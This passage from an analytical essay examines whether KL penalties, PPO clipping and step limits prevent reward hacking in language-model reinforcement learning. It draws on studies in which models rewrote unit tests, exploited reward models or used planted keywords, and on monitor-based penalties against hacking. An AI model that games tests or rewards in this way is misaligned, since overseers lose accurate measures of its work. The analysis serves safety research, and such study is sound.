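For the 0.16% exploit, the final share falls below half once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.155. The general threshold is $\Delta/\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$, which is about 0.072 for a one-in-a-million exploit. Under a step limit, a rare exploit only takes longer to spread, whereas under an anchor it also ends at a lower rate. At $\beta = 0.5$, the anchor prevents the 0.16% exploit for most practical purposes, since the exploit's share stays near 1% however long training runs.

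By the same calculation, a legitimate technique that starts in 0.16% of attempts and earns the same advantage also ends at 1.2%. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make rare successes common, so an anchor strong enough to exclude the exploit may also exclude much of what they wanted from training.

A weak anchor can still help on problems the starting model can already solve. The factor depends only on reward, so two outputs with the same reward keep the same relative probability they had in the starting model. In Deng and colleagues' test-rewriting environment, a correct solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5. If the starting model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and hacks the tests in 0.16%, the optimal policy produces about 62 correct solutions for every hack, whatever the value of $\beta$ (own calculation). If the starting model can't solve the problem, there are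 no correct solutions to limit the hack's share in this way.

The value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. A hack in that environment earns 3 points more than a failing program that compiles, which triples the threshold to about 0.47. GRPO makes the anchor weaker still against rare exploits, because its normalisation enlarges the advantage of a rare success while leaving the penalty unchanged. If only the exploit makes rewards differ and groups are large, the push and the penalty balance where

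$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \beta\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right).$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, an exploit that starts at 0.16% settles near 20% instead of 1.2%. When $\beta$ is below about 0.30, the exploit has no balance point and takes over (own derivation).

Recent training runs often use much weaker anchors than this, or none. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on hard programming problems with no KL penalty in one set of runs and a penalty weight of 0.01 in another. *DAPO* (2025), a widely cited training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. Under the plain formula, with a weight of 0.01 and an advantage of 1, an exploit's probability stays below one half only if it started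 below about one in $10^{43}$. The defenders are right about strong anchors, but an anchor this weak offers almost no protection against an exploit that training can find.

A cap on total distance has a similar problem. The policy must move at least 2.5 nats from its reference for an exploit to go from 0.16% to 50% of rollouts, and a cap of 0.1 nats would hold the exploit to about 4.3% (own calculations). But Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small chat model without a KL penalty and found that its quality peaked about 27 nats from the start with PPO and 39 with GRPO. Within 27 nats, a policy could switch entirely to a behaviour that began in about one in 500 billion rollouts (own calculation). A cap loose enough to allow that training would also allow almost any exploit likely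 to arise.

### True reward rises and then falls with distance

An anchor might still be worthwhile if staying close to the starting model gave more true reward for the same proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a reward model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer.

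Human judgements were too expensive to collect throughout training, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers set aside a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score served as the true reward, and the policy never trained on it directly. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance with a policy of 6 billion.

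As training moved the policy away from its start, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The stage at which the two move in opposite directions is over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, a simple law fitted the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants (the paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ is already the penalty weight here). Setting the derivative $a - b\ln d - b$ to zero gives the peak:

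$$d^{*} = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = b\,d^{*}.$$

The constant $a$ hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while $b$ shrank as the model grew. A modest reduction in $b$ can move the peak a long way. If $a/b$ rises from 2 to 3, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to about 55 (own calculation with invented values). A better reward therefore increases how far the policy can safely move, while a tighter anchor only restricts its movement.

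The fitted law also implies that the gold score returns to its starting level when $d$ reaches $e$ times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as expected when successive updates point in a common direction. At that rate, a run that peaks at step 100 would have lost all its gains by about step 270 (own derivation).

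Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of various strengths. With the stronger penalties, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point, so a suitable penalty could hold it short of the peak in gold score indefinitely. But at any given distance, the gold score was the same as without the penalty, so the effect resembled stopping the unpenalised run early. The proxy score at the same distance was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between apparent and actual quality.

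This result supports the view that limits prevent reward hacking, but only in a limited sense. A penalised run can stay at a safe distance without anyone halting it, but its model is no better than a checkpoint at the same distance in an unpenalised run. Choosing the right penalty strength also requires some knowledge of where the true reward peaks, which is the same information needed to decide when to stop an unpenalised run.

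One observation in the paper favours step limits, though the researchers couldn't explain it. PPO's limit on each update made the policy move away from its starting point much more slowly, and this seemed to produce less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did. One possible reason is that optimising under an explicit penalty yields the policy with the highest proxy score for its distance from the start, so it changes only in ways that raise that score, including ways that exploit the reward model's errors. A policy under step limits may also change in ways that don't raise the score, which would leave it less over-optimised at the same KL divergence.

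That explanation is untested, and the paper used the same PPO settings throughout, so it did not compare different clip ranges. The paper also warns that its finding on KL penalties might depend heavily on those settings. Its models exploited a learned reward gradually, across many prompts, and were too weak to manipulate it deliberately. A discrete hack, such as rewriting the tests, could behave differently.

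### When extreme scores cost almost no distance

A KL penalty can restrain a policy only if raising the proxy score further always requires moving further from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that this condition can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. If these errors make the starting policy's rewards heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

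Suppose a model is changed so that the combined probability of all outputs scoring above some high value $t$ rises to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, because each of these outputs scores more than $t$. The KL divergence from the original model is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\left(\ln\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)} - 1\right)$, where $\bar F(t)$ is the original chance of scoring above $t$. If that chance is $1/t^3$ and $c$ is 1, then with $t$ at 1,000 the outputs go from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which raises the average by about 1 point with a divergence of about 0.013 nats. With $t$ at a million, the same gain requires only about 0.00003 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, the gain requires about 1 nat however high $t$ goes (own calculations).

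The resulting policy behaves like its reference nearly all the time and is about as useful, even though its average score is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The proof concerns wasted training more than widespread cheating, since the exploit may appear in only a tiny share of rollouts. It also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more often move far from the reference than stay very close to it.

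Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random and model-written token sequences with two open reward models, and most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings that earned unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have moved 13.35 nats from its reference and raised its average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it could have missed strings with higher scores.

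The objection does not apply to tests that a program either passes or fails, because the reward has a maximum. No output in Deng and colleagues' environment can earn more than 3.5. The objection matters more for open-ended scores, such as a trading agent's profit, an example Kwa and colleagues discuss. They warn against simply capping such a score, because an agent with capped profits would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

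Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. But Gao and colleagues observed that true reward fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments were not independent of true quality, because the changes that inflated the proxy reward also made the responses worse.

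### Measuring distance by where the policy goes

KL divergence between action probabilities may be the wrong distance to limit. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. Average car speed, for example, is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. An agent trained to maximise it in a simulator learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the other cars waiting. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem did not show up in the usual link between speed and travel time.

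The researchers turned this into a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards there. With $J_1$ for the average proxy reward and $J_2$ for the true one, as before, they proved that

$$\frac{J_2(\pi)-J_2(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_2} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_1(\pi)-J_1(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_1} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

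Here $\mu_\pi$ is the new policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}} - 1$ over the new policy's behaviour. If the gain in proxy reward exceeds the square-root term, true reward must have risen too.

Suppose a starting policy solves 20% of tasks honestly, hacks 0.16% and fails the rest, and the proxy gives 1 point for either kind of pass. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is then 0.995. If training doubles the rate of both kinds of pass, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.18, and it actually rises by 0.20. If hacks instead grow to 50% while honest passes fall to 10%, the proxy still rises by 0.40, but the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.10, which is how much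 it falls (own calculations). The starting correlation gave almost no sign of this danger because hacks were so rare.

The example also shows why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the chi-squared divergence. KL divergence is 0.11 nats for the good outcome and 2.5 nats for the bad one, while the chi-squared divergence is 0.25 for the good outcome and about 155 for the bad one (own calculations). KL weights each action by the logarithm of how much more common it has become, whereas chi-squared uses the ratio itself, so a behaviour that has become 300 times as common dominates the chi-squared total.

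The occupancy measure matters when an agent acts many times in succession. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give a similar guarantee. Comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures for a chatbot that writes a single response, but not for agents that use tools or work over many turns.

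The table gives the median true reward from five runs per method in each environment. Higher is better, and scores for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No anchor | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
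| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Every agent trained without an anchor ended up worse than its reference policy, while those trained with the occupancy penalty all ended up better. These are the clearest results in favour of protection, though the benefit varied widely. The penalised agent achieved about 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in glucose control, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation (own calculations). The ordinary KL penalty prevented a collapse in both tasks but produced no real improvement over the reference policy.

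The guarantee has demanding conditions. The correlation must be positive, and estimating it requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The new policy must never do anything that the reference never does. The theorem can certify an improvement only after the policy has achieved one, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. The comparison in the table used the best penalty weight for each method, which is much harder to choose without access to the true reward. The researchers could not calculate occupancy divergence directly, so they trained a second network to estimate it.

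Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, make a more basic objection to limiting distance from the starting policy. A reward model is reliable on responses like those in its training data, and these need not match the responses that a distance limit allows. A tight limit excludes good responses that the reward model could judge correctly, and a loose one allows responses that it can't.

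Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) tries to keep the policy within the region covered by the reward model's training data. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in that data. When the policy picks a token with no support in the data, training assigns it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value, however far they take the policy from its starting point. In the researchers' tests, the reward model agreed with a stronger reward model on 75.9% of comparisons when the response contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when it contained unsupported ones.

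Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model against three proxies of different sizes. With BSPO, true reward kept rising at distances where it had already fallen under KL penalties of several strengths. BSPO did less well in a later benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where its true reward peaked at 0.96 points above the starting model, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method and used a much smaller policy, and comparing peaks doesn't show whether a method avoids a later decline. Still, BSPO's advantage evidently doesn't carry over to every set-up.

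The method has a further problem on programming tasks. A test function that approves everything is ordinary code, so each of its tokens may look normal. Also, because the grader is a program, it has no training data from which to learn the supported region. Dai and colleagues assume that the reward is accurate inside that region, and a loophole in the tests violates this assumption.

### Clipping and rare tokens

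A step limit might also protect by restricting rare behaviour more than common behaviour. PPO's clip range is proportional to the old probability, so a rare token's probability can rise only slightly in absolute terms. *DAPO* gives an example with a clip range of 0.2, in which a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its gradient vanishes, while one at 90% has no effective ceiling. If the common token goes to 99.9% in one update, its odds grow 111-fold, while the rare token's rise to 1.2% increases its odds by a factor of only 1.2 (own calculation). Clipping therefore favours honest work when honest work is common and the exploit is rare.

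Evidence suggests that clipping mainly affects improbable tokens. In the *DAPO* runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DLER* (2025), a study of how to shorten a model's reasoning, also found a large overlap between clipped tokens and improbable ones. But many of the clipped tokens were words that begin a new step of reasoning, so clipping often held back useful tokens.

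For that reason, developers have been loosening the limit. *DAPO* raised the upper clip range from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. The model's outputs became more varied, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 36 to 38 points, part of a total rise from 30 to 50 with the researchers' other changes. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) adopts the same change for programming, so that a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes all the tests, can produce a large update. A fake test function that gets broken code accepted can also produce a large update, because it too is rare and rewarded.

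None of these experiments measured reward hacking, so the effect on exploits is an inference. The arithmetic suggests that clipping would mostly affect how soon an exploit spreads. Raising the clip range to 0.28 lets the 0.16% exploit reach 50% in 24 full-sized updates instead of 32 (own calculation). *DAPO* made 16 updates per batch, and clipping gives this protection only when a developer makes more than one, because it does not affect the first.

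Clipping also affects how often rare behaviour appears, and the upper and lower limits have opposite effects. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that clipping upward changes in probability makes a model's outputs less varied, while clipping downward changes makes them more varied. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports matching results from runs with different clip settings. Tightening only the upper limit should therefore make both exploits and new skills harder to discover, while tightening only the lower limit may keep both appearing for longer.

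The delay could become lasting if the model gets good enough at solving problems honestly in the meantime. If all the honest responses in a GRPO group pass, a hack that also passes gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't reinforce the hack. But the *DAPO* recipe discards groups in which every response passes or every response fails, and samples more prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. Training then concentrates on problems that the model still sometimes fails, where a hack can get a higher reward than an honest attempt.

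## The case that the outcome depends on whether honest work pays

Training reinforces a hack only when it scores higher than the other responses to the same prompt, which usually include honest attempts. On the third view, training therefore ends up favoring whichever gets more reward on average, hacking or honest work, and the step size affects only how long this takes. A developer who wants to know whether a model will end up hacking should then look at how often its honest attempts succeed rather than at its clip range.

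### How the odds move

Take a model that either attempts a problem honestly or uses the exploit. Let $r_E$ and $r_H$ be the average rewards of the exploit and the honest attempt, and $p_E$ and $p_H$ their probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that natural gradient, applied to a table of action probabilities, is the same as an older rule called multiplicative weights. In the form given in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), each update multiplies an action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's expected reward and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Dividing the exploit's new probability by the honest attempt's removes the rescaling:

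$$\frac{p_E^{\text{new}}}{p_H^{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_E}{p_H}\,e^{\eta\,(r_E - r_H)}.$$

The log-odds change by $\eta$ times the difference in expected reward. A smaller $\eta$ shrinks the change but can't reverse its direction.

Plain policy gradient leads to the same conclusion. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under this method, a behaviour's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With only two behaviours, the direction of change therefore depends only on which one earns more.

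Suppose that any pass earns 1 point, honest or not, and that the exploit passes 95% of the time. If honest attempts pass 20% of the time, the exploit earns 0.75 points more on average. If they pass 97% of the time, it earns 0.02 points less. The table gives the number of natural gradient updates needed for the exploit to spread in the first case and to die out in the second (own calculations).

| Step size $\eta$ | Honest success 20%: exploit rises from 0.16% to 50% | Honest success 97%: exploit falls from 50% to 0.16% |
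|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 updates | 322 updates |
| 0.1 | 86 updates | 3,218 updates |
| 0.01 | 858 updates | 32,180 updates |

At every step size, the exploit spreads in the middle column and dies out in the last. But it dies out about 37 times more slowly than it spread, because its disadvantage is much smaller than its advantage was. A developer who lets an exploit take hold and then waits for honest work to displace it could wait a very long time.

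These calculations use exact average rewards, but real training uses samples. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that plain policy gradient still converges with probability 1 on the action with the highest average reward, at any constant learning rate. The proof covers a single choice between actions whose average rewards are fixed and all different. Natural gradient has no such guarantee when it learns from samples, because it can converge on a worse action before sampling the others enough.

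Very large steps can also let early luck decide the outcome in practice. In simulations with four actions, all ten runs converged on the best action at learning rates of 1 and 10. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still stuck near a worse action after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. Step size therefore has some influence on which behaviour wins, but smaller steps favour whichever behaviour earns more reward, so they help honest work only if honest work earns more.

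Averages across problems can also mislead. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so honest attempts compete with exploits largely within each problem. Suppose an exploit succeeds 95% of the time, while honest attempts always succeed on 97 problems out of 100 and never on the other three. Honest attempts lead by 2 percentage points overall, but the exploit leads by 95 on the three hard problems. A model that can tell which problems are hard could solve 97 honestly and cheat on three, which would reduce hacking but not prevent it.

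### When honest skill is still improving

The worked case kept the success rate of honest work fixed, but training is supposed to raise it. If it overtakes the exploit's success rate while the exploit is still rare, the exploit loses its advantage before it spreads, so delaying the exploit is enough to prevent it.

A simple model shows what this requires. Let $p$ be the exploit's share of attempts and $g$ its lead in expected reward, which starts at $g_0$. Assume that honest success improves in proportion to the share of honest attempts, since a model that is cheating gets no practice at solving problems. With $c$ for the speed of that improvement,

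$$\frac{d\ln p}{dt} = \eta\,(1-p)\,g, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\eta\,c\,(1-p).$$

Dividing one equation by the other cancels both $\eta$ and $1-p$. The exploit's share then peaks, at the moment when its lead reaches zero, at

$$p_{\max} = p_0\,e^{g_0^2/(2c)}.$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, honest skill never catches up and the exploit takes over (own derivation).

Suppose the step size is 0.1, an exploit starts at 0.16% of attempts and succeeds 95% of the time, and honest attempts initially succeed 20% of the time. If the honest success rate rises by one percentage point per update, the exploit peaks at 2.7% of attempts. At half a point per update it peaks at 44%, and at 0.4 points it takes over (own calculations). Near the threshold, a small difference in how fast honest attempts improve determines whether the exploit takes over.

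A lower learning rate doesn't help in this model. Cutting it by a factor of ten slows both the exploit and honest learning tenfold, so the same peak arrives ten times later. To help, a limit would have to slow the exploit more than it slows honest learning. If a limit halved the exploit's growth and left honest learning untouched, the run at 0.4 points per update would peak at 5.4% instead of ending in a takeover (own calculation).

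Clipping might slow an exploit more than honest learning when the exploit depends on rare tokens and honest progress depends on common ones. But it also holds back useful reasoning tokens, so it probably slows some honest learning too. An anchored penalty also slows honest learning when the honest solution is rare at first.

Raising the starting success rate has a larger effect, because the formula squares the exploit's initial lead. If honest attempts began at 50% instead of 20%, the exploit would peak at about 2% even if honest success improved by only 0.4 points per update (own calculation). This keeps working only if easy problems remain available throughout training. Deng and colleagues found that putting the easiest problems first made hacking start earlier, possibly because there were fewer correct solutions to compete with it later.

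Honest work also has to end up succeeding more often than the exploit. If its success rate levels off at 90% while the exploit's is 95%, the exploit keeps spreading, and the improvement in honest work has only delayed it. Exploits that disable a check can succeed almost every time, so honest work can at best tie with them. Under natural gradient, a tie leaves the odds of the model using the exploit unchanged, so the exploit's final share depends on how far it had spread before the tie.

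### Hacking that stopped and came back

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed the competition in two small language models, Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They chose models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks became standard, so that any hacking would come from the experiment's training. They trained the models on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps of GRPO, with 256 rollouts per step, a learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$ and a KL penalty weight of 0.001.

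Wu and Tang used the same reward as Deng and colleagues, 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing, and let the models rewrite the tests without encouraging it in any prompt. With each model, Wu and Tang saw the same sequence of behaviour across five random seeds:

- **Steps 0 to 10:** Many rollouts tried to rewrite the tests from the very first step, but most of these attempts failed because the model's own code could not pass the replacement tests.
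- **Steps 10 to 25:** The models mostly stopped tampering and attempted the problems honestly, but seldom solved them.
- **After about step 25:** Tampering returned in a form that no longer checked the code, and successful hacks came to dominate the rest of training.

The rewards explain why hacking declined at first. A failed hack earned at most 0.5 points, the same as a failed honest attempt, while an honest attempt occasionally earned 3.5. Tampering became worthwhile only once the models produced a version that worked. An exploit's success rate can change during training, just as honest skill can, so an early decline in hacking is no evidence that honest work has replaced it for good.

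Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts taught the models what a passing output looks like, which helped them cheat. A simpler explanation is that a working hack was present but rare all along. Suppose that honest attempts make up half of all rollouts and succeed 20% of the time, a working hack makes up 0.16% and succeeds 95% of the time, and everything else fails. Under plain policy gradient, the score of honest attempts at first rises about 36 times as fast as the hack's, because honest attempts are much more common (own calculation). As the failing responses disappear, the average reward approaches what honest attempts earn, so the growth of honest attempts stalls while the hack's continues. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

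By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it had access to the tests, and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without access, they solved 1.2% and 1.9%. The same models solved 15.2% and 6.8% after training without the loophole, so learning to hack had also displaced learning to solve the problems. Even at a 15.2% solve rate, an honest attempt would score less than 1 point on average, compared with 3.5 for a working hack (own calculation). On problems this hard, honest attempts were unlikely to become as rewarding as hacking within 200 steps.

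Wu and Tang then tested whether a shortage of honest reward caused the relapse. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and did not relapse before the run ended. Llama solved fewer of the problems and did relapse. These results fit the competition account, but Phi-4-mini might have relapsed with more training.

Easier problems may also reduce hacking by making models less likely to cheat before any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, with ten games for each combination. For most models and games, hacking became more common as difficulty increased, even though the models were not trained between levels. Harder problems may therefore favour an exploit in two ways, by raising the rate at which models initially use it and by lowering the reward for honest work.

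A second experiment by Wu and Tang separates these effects better. They capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and made hacking return sooner. If the capped runs used the easier problems, as they appear to have, then weakening the reinforcement of honest work was enough to make even Phi-4-mini return to hacking.

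This cap is a kind of limit on updates, but it applies only to honest work, so it favoured the exploit. A limit on hacks alone should favour honest work. Wu and Tang tried something close to this. They measured how strongly a model's internal activity resembled a pattern associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward of rollouts that scored above average on it. The better of two versions cut the final hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama. It also raised the share of problems solved honestly to 12.0% and 5.1%, respectively. Unlike an ordinary step limit, such a method has to recognise hacking, at least approximately.

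*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares the expected rewards of honest attempts and hacks in a similar test-rewriting environment. Wong and colleagues penalised hacks using a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, with random errors. At the point in training when hacking usually began, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so they earned about 1.25 points on average, compared with 0.8 for hacking. Without the monitor, a working hack earned 3.5. The simulated monitor suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, whose errors had patterns that the model could learn to exploit. Wong and colleagues also found less hacking when they included easier problems.

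*Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics chips, reports the same problem outside a purpose-built experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model often hacked the reward by reusing the reference program it was meant to improve. According to the paper, hacks were probably the only outputs that earned any reward, and GRPO's normalisation then reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but on harder tasks it sometimes improved only trivial parts of the program, so they also had to tighten the checks. Changing the model changes many things besides its success rate, so this is weaker evidence than the cap.

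These experiments support the claim that relative reward drives hacking, but none of them compared step sizes, so the claim that step size doesn't change which behavior wins still rests mainly on the mathematics.

### When the visible task is too easy or too hard

Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the honest task in its planted-keyword experiments. In these runs, the hidden word was "silver", and the task was to write short texts that followed a list of rules. The company changed how many rules counted and how the visible score combined them.

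| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every rule or score nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Follow only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Follow any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking began earliest when the visible task was out of the model's reach and latest when the model could still improve at it. The company's explanation is that each update carries little information, so learning from the visible reward leaves less room to learn from the hidden one, and vice versa. When every response gets the lowest or the highest visible score, only the hidden word makes some responses score better than others.

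The differences between neighbouring rows may be noise. The average over all rules reached the halfway point at step 58, but in another experiment, a run with no added instructions reached it at step 64, apparently with the same set-up. If the set-ups were the same, gaps of four to seven steps mean little. The gap between 38 and 77 is harder to attribute to noise, though the company does not report repeated runs.

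It is also unclear how the visible score slowed the hidden one. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation would dilute the hidden reward whenever the visible score varied, but the software doesn't do this by default. The Adam optimiser could have a similar effect, because it also rescales updates.

Defenders of the delay view can point out that hacking reached half of responses in every row. It took about twice as long to reach that level under the most favourable conditions as under the least favourable, but still did so within 100 steps. The company describes the slowest run as only a partial hack, so its final hack rate might also have been lower, but the run was too short to tell.

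However, the design made lasting prevention almost impossible. A response could follow every rule and also contain "silver", so the highest-scoring policy did both. Getting better at the rules could delay hacking for a while, but it could never remove the extra reward for the word. Hacking became even easier when the company added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The company says this happened because the new rule made the visible score harder to raise. The penalty for breaking the rule was probably also too small. With ten equally weighted rules, breaking one loses a tenth of the visible score, so using the word still raises the total reward whenever the hidden reward has more than about 9% of the total weight (own calculation).

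Test tampering is different because an honest solution that passes already earns the full 3.5 points, so tampering can't raise its score. Getting better at honest solutions could therefore, in principle, keep a model from learning to tamper. But if a reward model gives extra credit for flattery, a correct answer with flattery will always score higher than a correct answer without it, however good the model becomes at the task.

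## Whether exploits appear abruptly during training

A limit on update size slows an exploit only if the exploit spreads through many small changes. If a model could go from never cheating to always cheating in one update, a tighter limit would give a developer little extra warning. Skalse and colleagues write that reward hacking can occur suddenly, and cite plots from 2018 and 2022 in which the true reward rises with the proxy and then collapses. But a collapse in true reward doesn't show how fast the model's behaviour changed, and their own figure is an illustration rather than a plot of data.

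### What "abrupt" can mean

In the strict sense, an abrupt change is a discontinuity, a jump that doesn't shrink as the updates get smaller. A language model's output probabilities can't jump this way because they vary continuously with its parameters. Its visible behaviour still can, if a researcher always takes the most likely token instead of sampling. When there are two possible tokens, this method switches from never picking one to always picking it as its probability passes 50%. In *Countdown-Code*, the model that cheated most did so on 96.3% of problems when it always took the most likely token and on 85.0% when it sampled. The method made little difference for another model, which cheated on about 60% either way.

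A rise can also be continuous but fast. The hack rate then passes through every intermediate value in so few updates that a developer who tests the model every fifty steps sees only the levels before and after the rise.

Finally, a change can look sudden because batches are too small to measure low rates. In a batch of 128 rollouts, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 0.8%, and a batch with no hacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. If an exploit grew a thousandfold, from one in a million rollouts to one in a thousand, about seven in eight batches would still contain no example of it (own calculations).

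The definition of a hack can also hide early growth. In Deng and colleagues' second environment, where the grader runs only the examples printed in the prompt, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every other test. A program that hard-codes the examples and happens to pass one other test does not count. This strict definition avoids labeling genuine but flawed solutions as hacks, but it misses some real hacks.

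### Why steady growth looks like a switch

The growth laws derived earlier contain no jump, yet they produce curves that look like one. With group-normalised updates and large groups, the exploit's share $p$ grows at the rate $\eta\,(p(1-p))^{3/2}$. Integrating this gives the time to go from a share $p_a$ to a share $p_b$:

$$t = \frac{2}{\eta}\left(S(p_b) - S(p_a)\right), \qquad S(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

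An exploit that starts at a share of 0.16% takes $41.6/\eta$ updates to reach 5% and another $16.5/\eta$ to go from 5% to 95%, so the first phase lasts about 2.5 times as long as the second. If the exploit starts at one in 100,000, the first phase lasts about 38 times as long. The share gains percentage points about 2,000 times faster at 50% than at 0.16%, although the same rule governs its growth throughout (own calculations).

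The other two laws give different shapes. The table shows the length of the quiet stretch divided by the length of the climb (own calculations).

| Growth law | Starting at 0.16% | Starting at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Group-normalised, large groups | 2.5 | 38 |
| Plain policy gradient | 12 | about 2,000 |

An exploit can therefore look gradual under one algorithm and sudden under another, even with the same reward and the same starting model.

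Small groups lengthen the period in which an exploit stays rare. If a model samples sixteen responses per prompt, an exploit that occurs in 0.16% of responses appears in only about 2.5% of groups, and the other groups do not reinforce it. Averaging over all possible groups of sixteen raises the ratio from 2.5 to about 8.5 (own calculation). Larger groups shorten the period, which is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start earlier.

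Under these laws, the learning rate only rescales time, so it cancels out of all the ratios. Cutting it to a tenth gives a developer ten times as many updates in which to notice the climb, but it also makes the flat period before the climb ten times longer, so the curve keeps the same shape.

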